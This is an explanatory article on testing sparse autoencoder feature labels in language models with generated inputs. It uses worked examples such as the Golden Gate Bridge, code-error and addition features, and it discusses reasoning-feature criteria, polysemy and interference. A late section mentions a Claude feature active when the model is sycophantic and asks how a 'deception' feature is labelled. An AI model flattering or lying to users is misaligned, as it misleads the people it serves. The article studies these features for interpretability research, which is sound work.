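# Telling abstract from spurious sparse autoencoder features with generated inputs

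## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets its label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It represents that activity as a combination of a few active units out of thousands or millions. Each unit is a *feature*, and many features have a recognisable subject, such as Arabic text, neuroscience or a particular bridge. Researchers identify these subjects only after training, usually by reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly (its *top-activating examples*), and summarise them in a short description called the feature's *label*.

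It can be hard to tell how broad a feature's label should be. Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly are all Python error messages. The feature may track Python errors, mistakes of any kind, or just the word "Error", and the passages alone may not be enough to tell which. Generated inputs can help, especially inputs unrelated to Python that still activate the feature.

### From a layer's activity to a few active features

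A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, a vector $x$. Individual neurons tend to encode many concepts at once (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*), so reading them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the same vector with a larger set of units, called features, and allows only a few of them to be active together. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an SAE with 16,384 features for a vector of 3,584 numbers, taken from layer 31 of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B.

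The first step is the encoder. For feature $i$ it multiplies the numbers in $x$ by a set of weights $e_i$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b_i$. A nonlinearity called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The result is the feature's *activation* on that token. Most activations come out as zero, and the full list of them is the sparse code. The decoder turns this code back into a vector. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the activations, plus a constant:

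$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to lower a loss, averaged over a large number of tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second penalizes activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version, which multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged. Another common version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. Neither version has a term that rewards meaningful features, so the finding that features often match human concepts is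 empirical and has to be checked for each feature.

A toy case with two numbers and three features shows the arithmetic. Take $\lambda = 0.2$ and a decoder constant of zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Constant | Direction | Activation on (3, 4) | Activation on (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| B | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.9 | 1.7 |

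On the vector (3, 4), only C is active. The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.01. The sparsity penalty is 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, so the loss is 0.99. Setting A to 3 and B to 4 would rebuild the vector exactly, but the penalty would raise the loss to 1.40. The loss produces sparsity because it is lower for one feature that fits well than for two that fit exactly. The penalty also makes the loss lower when C is 4.9 than when it is 5, the exact value. Templeton and colleagues call this systematic underestimate shrinkage and consider it one of the method's faults.

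### When a feature counts as active

The last column of the table shows that a feature can be active even when it isn't needed to rebuild the vector. The vector (3, 0) lies exactly along A's direction, so A alone would rebuild it, but C also comes out at 1.7 because its direction partly overlaps with A's. C is active here by the usual definition. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), for instance, counts every activation above zero.

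In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold. Totals at or below the threshold become zero, and larger totals pass through unchanged. With a threshold of 2, C would output 0 on (3, 0) and still output 4.9 on (3, 4). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Saying that a feature was active is a weaker claim for a plain ReLU SAE, where any positive value counts, than for a JumpReLU SAE, where the value must exceed the threshold. A test that depends on whether an unusual input leaves a feature active needs to report the activation value, and preferably also its size relative to the feature's maximum.

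### How a language model writes and tests a label

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted a large set of interpretable features from a one-layer model, and people could still read through a good share of them. Sparse autoencoders can now have millions of features, too many for people to read through, so language models write most labels.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early protocol that shows the basic steps. The researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded a feature's activation on every token. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the activations themselves, and asked for an explanation of the feature, which became its label. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the activation on each token of some test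 fragments. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. The test fragments totaled only 640 tokens per feature. A random sample that small would seldom contain a strong activation, so the researchers mixed random fragments with top-activating ones.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, reduced the computation this procedure needs by treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In their *detection* test, the scoring model uses the label to identify which whole excerpts should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it classifies whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the right ones. Using both tests is helpful because they can disagree. One feature's label, about verbs linking a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection because it described the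 right kind of word but was far too vague about the surrounding text. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings of how well labels fitted excerpts, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for predicted activations and 0.59 for detection.

A label's score is most informative when the label is tested on new text. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports correlations on the same sequences from which the model wrote the explanations, so they measure how well an explanation summarizes those sequences more than how well it predicts the feature's activity on new ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test, which uses separate articles for writing and testing labels and has two language models test each other's labels.

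In the study by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 Gemma features, and judged between 45 and 51 per cent of them to be well explained by their labels. These figures are rough because each researcher gave a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest, not very accurately. Nobody knows independently what a feature represents, so each check compares a label with more activations or with another reader's opinion.

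### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known attempt to check a single label is in Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. One feature's top-activating examples all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

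The researchers first tested the feature's *specificity*, meaning whether the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. They drew roughly 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, use a rubric to rate how well each passage matched the label. They also read some of the ratings themselves. Passages with strong activations all matched the label closely. Those with weaker activations matched less well, and included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

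Anthropic's researchers did not find this alarming. They argued that very weak activations probably mean little and that the largest ones have the most effect on what the model does. They had also seen that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the rebuilt vectors much worse. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique that appeared soon afterwards, used the same graph to argue that the label fits few of the feature's activations. Most of them are weak, and the text at a median activation was rated as unrelated to the bridge. The critic estimated by eye that the label fitted fewer than 10 per cent of the activations. Anthropic's public display made this hard to notice, because it sampled passages at evenly spaced activation levels without showing how few activations the upper levels contain.

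Both readings of the graph are sound, and the choice between them depends on how the feature is used. Strong activations matter to someone who turns the feature up to change the model's output. The critic's point matters when a feature is used as an alarm, such as a code-error feature that halts a system, because a low threshold produces many false positives and a high one misses real cases. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is accurate for this feature only if it specifies how strong the activation has to be.

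*Sensitivity* is the converse property, which is whether the feature is reliably active when the bridge is in the text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement described the feature this way, as a combination of neurons that activates on a mention or a picture of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues said they could not measure sensitivity rigorously at scale, partly because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language they tested. The Russian sentence translates the name into Russian words, so the feature cannot depend on the English spelling. The feature was also active on photographs of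 the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text data. The researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so this result shows that the feature can respond to images of the bridge, but not how often it does.

This is good evidence that the feature responds to a concept and not just a string of letters. It is much weaker evidence that the label has the right breadth, because the check only used sentences about one bridge and photographs of it. A feature for San Francisco landmarks, or for famous suspension bridges, could also have passed.

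### Several labels for the same examples

Templeton and colleagues also found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for popular tourist attractions, which is active on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Another, for transit infrastructure, covers bridges, trains, ferries and tunnels. If the Golden Gate Bridge were the only landmark in a collection of text, the tourist attraction feature and the Golden Gate Bridge feature could easily have the same top-activating examples, and a careful reader would give them the same label.

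The excerpts shown to the labelling model affect how broad its label is. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, when they showed only the strongest examples. When they showed examples from the whole range of activation, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label had 93 per cent accuracy on detection, against 74 per cent for the narrower one. Wider sampling doesn't always give a better label, though. For another feature, the strongest examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample gave a muddled label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

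A label that is too broad can easily score well on further text. A 2024 post on automatic labelling by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" covers every activation, so it scores very well on active excerpts. To show that the label is too broad, the test must include excerpts where "stop" appears in another context and the feature is inactive. Random inactive text rarely includes such excerpts, since most features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of a dataset and almost any random excerpt is about something else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder cases, inactive excerpts on which a feature with a similar direction is active, but the test can only use those that already exist in the collection.

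*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a real feature with the same fault. The feature's public label was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. Texts about the programming language Dart and certain Dart objects activated it strongly.

A search through a dataset also finds only what the dataset contains. Templeton and colleagues took their text examples from two public collections that had none of the human–assistant dialogue Anthropic had used to fine-tune Claude, and warned that features specific to dialogue might not show up clearly. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through an SAE with about 131,000 features, 15 per cent of the features were never active. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, 1 per cent were never active. The limit is harder to notice when a feature is active.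 If a feature responds to Python errors, and the collection has plenty of them but hardly any mistakes in cookery or music, the top-activating examples will be Python errors whether or not the feature would also respond to the other mistakes. After two hours with fixed examples, one researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues asked for a box in which to type new text and see whether the feature was active.

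## Rival explanations of a feature and what each one predicts

New text can help distinguish between explanations of a feature only if they predict different activations on that text. A feature whose top-activating examples are all Python error messages may track just that category. It may track a broader concept, such as mistakes of any kind, which would make it an *abstract feature*. It may instead track a *cue*, a surface property that tends to occur with the concept, such as the word "Error". It may also track several unrelated things, of which Python errors produce the highest activations, or it may have no stable meaning, in which case the top examples are misleading.

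### Four versions of a recipe

Four versions of a bread recipe can distinguish most of these explanations. The recipe calls for either a teaspoon of salt or, by mistake, a cup, and its title is either "Trial and Error Bread" or "Sunday Bread". None of the versions is about Python. The table's row for a feature that tracks several unrelated things uses Python errors and tide tables as the example.

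| Explanation | Concept with cue (cup, "Trial and Error") | Concept without cue (cup, "Sunday") | Cue without concept (teaspoon, "Trial and Error") | Neither (teaspoon, "Sunday") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The category: Python errors | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| A broader concept: mistakes of any kind | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A cue: the word "Error" | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
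| Several unrelated things | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive here, but active on a tide table |
| No stable meaning | No reliable pattern | No reliable pattern | No reliable pattern | No reliable pattern |

The most useful texts are the salty Sunday recipe and the correct "Trial and Error" recipe, because the broader-concept and cue explanations predict opposite results for them. A text with both the mistake and the word can't distinguish between these explanations, but a dataset is likely to contain such texts because mistakes and the word "error" tend to occur together. The correct Sunday recipe tests whether the feature is active on all recipes.

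The feature might also respond to some combination of the mistake and the word. If it requires both, it would be active only on the text that has both. If either is enough, it would be active on every text except the correct Sunday recipe, which has neither.

Four inactive results would not prove that the feature tracks Python errors. It might track errors in all programming languages, and none of the recipes could reveal that. Inputs from outside the category therefore need to include close neighbours, such as errors in another language, as well as distant cases. The recipes also would not show whether the feature activates on tide tables, because finding that takes a wide search through unrelated text. A proper test also requires running many texts of each kind and reporting how many activate the feature.

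GPT-5 had labelled one feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". For *SAEExplainer*, a language model wrote a sentence to fit that label, about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it on. The feature's activation on this sentence was 0. A list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates" gave 12.44, more than four times the feature's highest recorded value in the public database Neuronpedia. The grammatical label looks far too broad, but the feature might respond to "Hates" anywhere or only in a title, since the word appeared only in titles. An ordinary sentence about someone who hates Mondays would help to decide between these explanations.

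The possibility that a feature has no stable meaning is harder to dismiss than it looks. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of attempts to suppress personal information with SAEs, reviews an experiment in which researchers trained SAEs on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. In another experiment it reviews, random features did about as well as fully trained SAEs on tests of interpretability, probing and editing. A tidy set of top-activating examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Even a random model receives different numbers for different words, so a feature that responds to one word could presumably arise there too. A feature of a random model that responded to the same concept in new wordings and settings would be much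 more surprising.

### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues ran a series of tests like this by hand on a feature from the smallest of their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about a million features. They chose programming text because it allows precise statements about what is correct.

The first input was a short Python session that defines a function for adding two numbers, `left` and `right`, but misspells the second as `rihgt` in the line that adds them. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. The session stops before Python prints an error message, so words such as "Error" and "Traceback" can't explain the activation. Most other explanations are still possible: Python errors, errors in any programming language, misspellings in general, or just the letters "rihgt".

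The researchers then tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and the feature was active on both, so it does not respond only to Python. But both snippets contain the same misspelling, "rihgt", so a feature for that misspelling, or for misspelled words in general, would also have been active on them.

The next inputs were ordinary English with typos. One asked for help simplifying walking directions and included the instruction "turn rihgt". The feature was inactive. Because this test keeps the misspelling but removes the code, it rules out the letters "rihgt" on their own and misspellings in general. It also counts against mistakes of any kind, since a typo in prose is a mistake. Misspellings in code and errors in code remain possible explanations.

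Two more Python sessions distinguished between those explanations. One divides 1 by 0, and the other defines a function that prints a message `n` times and then calls it with `n` equal to −1. The feature was active on both, although neither contains a misspelling, so "misspellings in code" is too narrow.

Another possibility is that the feature indicates that an error message is about to appear. The call with −1 is weak evidence that it responds to the mistake instead. Python doesn't treat this call as an error, and the loop runs zero times and prints nothing, but Claude may have wrongly expected a message.

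Templeton and colleagues also found the feature active on dataset examples of array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, writes to a null pointer, false assertions such as `1==2`, and programs that exit with a nonzero code. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but said that they had not shown that it covers every kind and that they suspected many features represent different kinds of error. Their conclusion is thus mostly about what activates the feature, and its *sensitivity* to code errors in general remains unknown.

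Some of these examples don't fit the word "error" well. A program can exit with a nonzero code on purpose, to report a failure. Several of the strongest examples are code that someone apparently wrote to crash, including a function called `thisFunctionCrashes`. "Code that fails" describes them at least as well as "mistakes in code". Only one example, the call with −1, favours "mistakes in code", because it is a mistake that doesn't make the program fail.

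The feature might also respond to surprising code, whether or not the code is wrong. The sequence doesn't include correct code with an odd but valid variable name, which would test this. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* asserts that the feature is active on many things that are not code errors, but gives no examples or rate. The published tests are good evidence against several narrow explanations, but they provide little information about how often the feature is wrong because most steps use only one or two inputs.

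### The addition feature

A second feature from the same SAE, active on the names of functions that add numbers, allowed tighter comparisons. It was active on the function name `bar` when the function returned the sum of its two inputs but not when it returned their product, so the feature can't be tracking the name itself.

A more serious rival explanation is that the feature responds to a plus sign anywhere in the preceding text. To test this, the researchers wrote two snippets that both define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies. In one snippet `bar` calls `foo`, and in the other it calls `goo`. Both contain the plus sign, so if this explanation were right, the feature would respond to `bar` the same way in each. Instead, it was active on `bar` only when `bar` called `foo`. The feature seems to depend on what `bar` computes, which a reader can only work out by following the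 call to another function.

These comparisons are stronger than the early steps of the code-error sequence because the two texts differ so little. They still don't establish how broad a concept of "addition" the feature represents. In Python the plus sign also joins two strings, and a program can add numbers without a plus sign, for example by calling `sum` or by subtracting a negative. A feature for addition should be inactive on the joined strings and active on both ways of adding without a plus sign. Templeton and colleagues also changed both features' activations and observed the model's output, which is a separate kind of evidence.

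### Broader concept or false positive

Suppose the Python-error feature activates on the recipe with a cup of salt. The label "mistakes of any kind" correctly predicts this, but under the label "Python errors" the recipe is a *false positive*, an input that activates the feature but lacks the claimed concept. The activation is the same under either label, so we can't tell from it alone whether the feature is broad or unreliable.

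This is a version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies to machine learning. For example, a mental state that horses usually cause might also occur when someone sees a cow in poor light. The state could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "a horse, or a cow in poor light" and never be mistaken. If a state represents whatever causes it, the second description always fits, and mistakes become impossible. Some theories avoid this by tying what a state represents to its function in a larger system. For a feature, that function is the effect its activation has later in the model, which can't be found by testing only what activates the feature.

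Templeton and colleagues' transit infrastructure feature raises the same difficulty. Besides bridges and tunnels, it is active on wormholes, and weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The researchers gave the through-holes as an example of weak activations that are still related to the label. "Ways of getting through something" would cover all of these cases, but it is easy to think of after seeing the through-holes, and a sceptic could just as well call the through-hole activations false positives. The wider concept becomes a serious hypothesis when it predicts something new. For instance, it might predict that the feature will be active on keyholes and the eyes of needles, and inactive on a dispute about train drivers' pay.

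The timing of a hypothesis matters because a researcher who has already seen the activations can choose among many concepts that fit them. Suppose that each of 20 wrong hypotheses has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A hypothesis that someone thinks of afterwards can still be right, but it needs to be tested on new inputs, because the inputs that suggested it shouldn't also count as evidence for it.

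An explanation also needs to predict where the feature will be *inactive*. "Mistakes or recipes" explains activity on the salty recipe just as well as "mistakes of any kind" does. The two differ on a correct recipe, which should activate the feature only if it tracks recipes too. Someone who keeps adding exceptions to a label can fit any set of past results, but each exception adds a prediction that a new text can test. Templeton and colleagues' code-error sequence is persuasive largely because each new kind of input could have contradicted an explanation that fit the earlier results.

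Language models can now run this cycle too. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent proposes a hypothesis about an SAE feature of Google's Gemma-2-2B, tests it, and refines it in response to criticism and failures. The workflow keeps a running count of the hypotheses tested and reports the total number of test cases in its final summary, so a reader can tell whether a successful label was the first attempt or the twentieth. The agent also checks that the hypothesis fits the language or subject under study. This check probably prevents some irrelevant labels, but it could also discourage the agent from proposing a concept that extends well beyond that language or subject.

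### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

The same distinctions apply to features that supposedly track an activity such as reasoning, where it is less obvious what counts as the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria that a feature must meet to count as a genuine reasoning feature:

- *Reasoning specificity*: the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
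- *Non-spurious correlation*: the feature is inactive on text without reasoning that merely contains phrases common in reasoning text, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- *Semantic invariance*: the feature's activation stays roughly the same when a paraphrase changes the tone, vocabulary or presentation but keeps the logic.

In the recipe table, non-spurious correlation covers text with the cue but not the concept, and semantic invariance covers text with the concept but with different cues or none. Reasoning specificity is a weaker test, because reasoning text usually contains both the cue and the concept. For example, models often write "wait" when they reconsider a step, so a feature that detects the word but doesn't represent reconsidering could still separate reasoning from other text very well. Turning that feature up could even make a model write "wait" more often and sound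 more reflective.

No feature that Ma and colleagues tested met their definition, which they call intentionally strict. There are good reasons to think the definition excludes too much. They accept that words such as "therefore" can be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed, yet a feature that responds to both an inference and the word that introduces it would not meet the definition if the word alone activated it. Ma and colleagues also note that their results do not rule out features that mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features.

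Requiring broad coverage may also be a problem. SAEs often divide a wide subject among several features, and larger SAEs divide it more finely. In Templeton and colleagues' study, one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest. If SAEs divide reasoning in the same way, one feature might track counterfactual reasoning and another deduction. Either could be a good abstract feature and still be inactive on much of the text that involves reasoning.

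The requirement to be inactive on cue phrases is also very demanding if read literally, since one false positive would violate it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would fail a similar rule because it activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Ma and colleagues used a looser standard in their tests with counterexamples, counting a false positive only when the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples.

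The criteria are reasonable for the claim that a single feature represents reasoning as such. They are too strict for the weaker claim that a feature carries some information about reasoning, since a feature that fails them may still carry a good deal. The evidence can also be uneven across the criteria, as it is for the code-error feature. That feature did well on a version of non-spurious correlation, because it was inactive on the misspelling in prose, and on something like semantic invariance, because it was active on similar bugs in Python, C and Scheme. But nobody has shown that it is reliably active on code errors, so the evidence is weakest for the first criterion, which the usual methods of selecting features are mainly designed to satisfy.

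### Representing a behaviour and having it

Even a feature that is active exactly when a model reasons might not represent reasoning. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) makes this point about the "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, and the same could be true of a model. Sycophancy is more like a character trait or a behavioral tendency. The concept might also be active, for example if the model explicitly aimed to be sycophantic, but the feature's activation doesn't show this. Chalmers suggests that some features correspond to properties of the system, others to concepts, and perhaps others to whole propositions or to attitudes such as uncertainty.

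Chalmers distinguishes two common grounds for saying that a state represents something. The first is information, meaning that the state correlates with the thing under the relevant conditions. The second is use, meaning that the state drives further processing or behaviour directed at the thing. He thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. Generated inputs mainly provide evidence about information, and so do all three of Ma and colleagues' criteria. Even with carefully chosen snippets, activations alone can't show that the model uses the addition feature to add.

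Generated inputs can separate a behaviour from talk about it. A feature for sycophantic behaviour should be active on a reply that praises a bad poem extravagantly and never mentions flattery, while a feature for the concept should be active on a dry encyclopaedia entry on sycophancy. Some features respond to both kinds of text, such as the security vulnerability features that Templeton and colleagues report, which are active on vulnerable code and on abstract discussions of vulnerabilities. They also caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Someone who labels a feature "deception" should therefore decide before testing whether it ought to be active on a lie, on an essay about lying, or on both.

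## Why a feature can fire without its concept

Even a well-trained SAE can have a feature that is active on the word "therefore" and inactive on reasoning that doesn't use it. Training favours features that reconstruct the model's activity with little activation, and a recurring word can take much less activation to represent than the reasoning around it. Other misleading activations come from how the model stores concepts, or from choices researchers make before training. Depending on the cause, a feature may be active when its concept is absent or inactive when it is present. The second error can make an abstract feature look narrow.

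### A steady cue and a varied concept

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical argument that sparsity favours cues. They model the activity on reasoning text as the sum of two parts. One part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always adds the same direction $v_1$ with strength $a$. The other part is the reasoning itself. People and models can phrase and order the same reasoning in many ways, so this part varies at random over $k-1$ other directions:

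$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $g$ is a random combination of $v_2, \dots, v_k$ with an average squared length of 1, and $b$ sets its strength. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the SAE has one feature for each, so it could reconstruct $h$ exactly if activation were not penalized.

An L1 penalty charges $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. The best code then moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops any coefficient smaller than that. The cue has a single coefficient, which shrinks from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. The reasoning has $k-1$ coefficients with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so the more directions it varies over, the more of them fall below the cut-off. Ma and colleagues prove that the energy (squared length) that survives from the reasoning part is on average at most

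$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that the cue and the reasoning are equally strong, with $a = b = 1$, and that $\lambda = 0.4$, which puts the cut-off at 0.2.

| Directions in total, $k$ | Typical reasoning coefficient | $u$ | Bound on reasoning energy kept | Exact average kept | Cue energy kept |
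|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.2 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 64% |
| 101 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64% |

The cue keeps the same share in both cases, while the reasoning almost disappears when it varies over 100 directions.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning has no steady direction of its own. If some direction were active whenever the model reasoned, the same calculation would preserve it as well as it preserves the cue. So the theorem shows what sparsity does to a concept that varies this much, but not that reasoning is such a concept. It also assumes a perfect set of directions, which leaves out training, and it allows negative coefficients, which a ReLU rules out. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, but it is weak at realistic sizes. With 64 active features and $k = 1{,}001$, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it excludes nothing. They present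 the theory as motivation for their experiments, in which inserting a few telltale words into ordinary text activated many candidate reasoning features.

A feature that represents only the cue will match the cue row of the recipe table. It will not fire on reworded examples of the concept, even those from the original category.

### One word with several meanings

Sometimes a feature responds to the word that names its concept, even when the word has another meaning. A language model starts from the same vector for "bank" whether the text is about money or a river, and later layers add information from the context. A feature that depends mainly on the shared starting vector will fire on both meanings.

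Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared how word and meaning affect neurons' responses. Using 407 ambiguous words from a collection in which people had labeled each word's sense, they formed pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neurons responded more similarly to the same word with different meanings than to different words with the same meaning.

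They then examined SAEs for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They called a feature sense-blind if its average activations on two senses of a word differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18 and 32 per cent of the active features in each layer were sense-blind, and an SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same figures. One feature was about equally active on both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Its public label described intensifying adjectives and adverbs, yet it was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs.

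Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sense-blind features encode word form, but a feature could be sense-blind for other reasons. A feature for nouns, or for formal prose, should be equally active on both senses of "bank", and their measure would count it as sense-blind. The feature with 232 words can't be specific to any one of them. The share of features that respond to particular words could therefore be much smaller than the 18 to 32 per cent that don't distinguish senses.

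The effect also weakens with depth. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated how much more a shared word raises similarity than a shared meaning does, as a fraction of the range between their most and least similar pairs. This fraction fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across GPT-2's layers, and was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the starting vectors alone. They take the comparison as evidence that the effect isn't merely inherited from the input, but the figures fit inheritance at least as well, with context gradually weakening the word's influence. Tests should therefore turn up more of these features in early layers than in late ones.

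A feature labelled "Python exceptions" may respond only to the word "exception". If so, it will be active on text such as "open every day with the exception of Tuesday" and inactive on a crash report that uses the word "fault" instead.

### Interference between overlapping directions

A false positive can also occur when a text contains neither the concept nor any cue for it. Models represent many more concepts than a vector has numbers, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Every other concept in the text therefore contributes to a feature's total, as with feature C in the toy example. This unwanted contribution, called *interference*, equals the other concept's strength times its overlap with the feature's encoder weights.

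Overlap is usually measured as a cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared features for texts that begin with letter pairs such as "ap" and "ad". The median cosine between their directions was 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 features and 0.008 in one with about 131,000. Suppose another concept is present with a strength of 20 and a feature's encoder weights point along its decoder direction. A cosine of 0.144 then adds 2.9 to the feature's total, and a cosine of 0.008 adds 0.16. If the threshold is 1, only the larger overlap activates the feature.

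Training can reduce interference by turning the encoder weights away from neighbouring concepts, and a threshold removes small amounts of it. Most of the remaining interference should be weak, but a strong activation can make up for a small overlap. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature for the word "short" in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the value for the main "starts with S" feature. But the "short" feature was about five times as active as the main one, so it added roughly as much along that direction.

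Interference would make a feature activate weakly on generated texts about some other subject. These activations would grow as that subject becomes more prominent and disappear at a higher threshold. A feature for a broad concept should be about as active on clear cases outside the original category as on cases inside it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks could fit either explanation. Peng and colleagues suggest that the directions for San Francisco landmarks overlap because they share a component for the region. If so, the weak activations would carry information about San Francisco but wouldn't justify the label "San Francisco landmarks".

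### The wrong number of active features

Before training an SAE, researchers choose its L0, the number of features that should be active on an average token, either directly or through the penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an L0 that is too low produces features that mix concepts. Many papers instead treat L0 as a matter of preference, with a lower L0 giving simpler descriptions and a higher one giving more accurate reconstructions.

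Their smallest simulation has five concepts, each present 40 per cent of the time, so two are present on average. One of them, the companion, tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. The researchers then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each picked up a positive component of the companion. When the researchers changed the simulation so that the companion tended not to occur with the other four, those features picked up a negative component of it.

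SAEs mix concepts because doing so lowers the reconstruction error. When too few features can be active, a feature reconstructs more of the vector if it also includes part of another concept that often occurs with its own. In a larger simulation with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average, the researchers set L0, the number of active features, to 5. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions, so training moves away from the correct directions. This low L0 affected every feature. An L0 that is too high also mixes concepts, but many features remain correct.

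Nobody knows the right L0 for an SAE trained on a real language model. In the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features were best at detecting known concepts when L0 was around 200, but many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The best value probably depends on the SAE's size and on the layer, and the researchers' diagnostic sometimes gave a wide range of acceptable values. Their evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse is good, but it doesn't show how badly any particular feature is affected.

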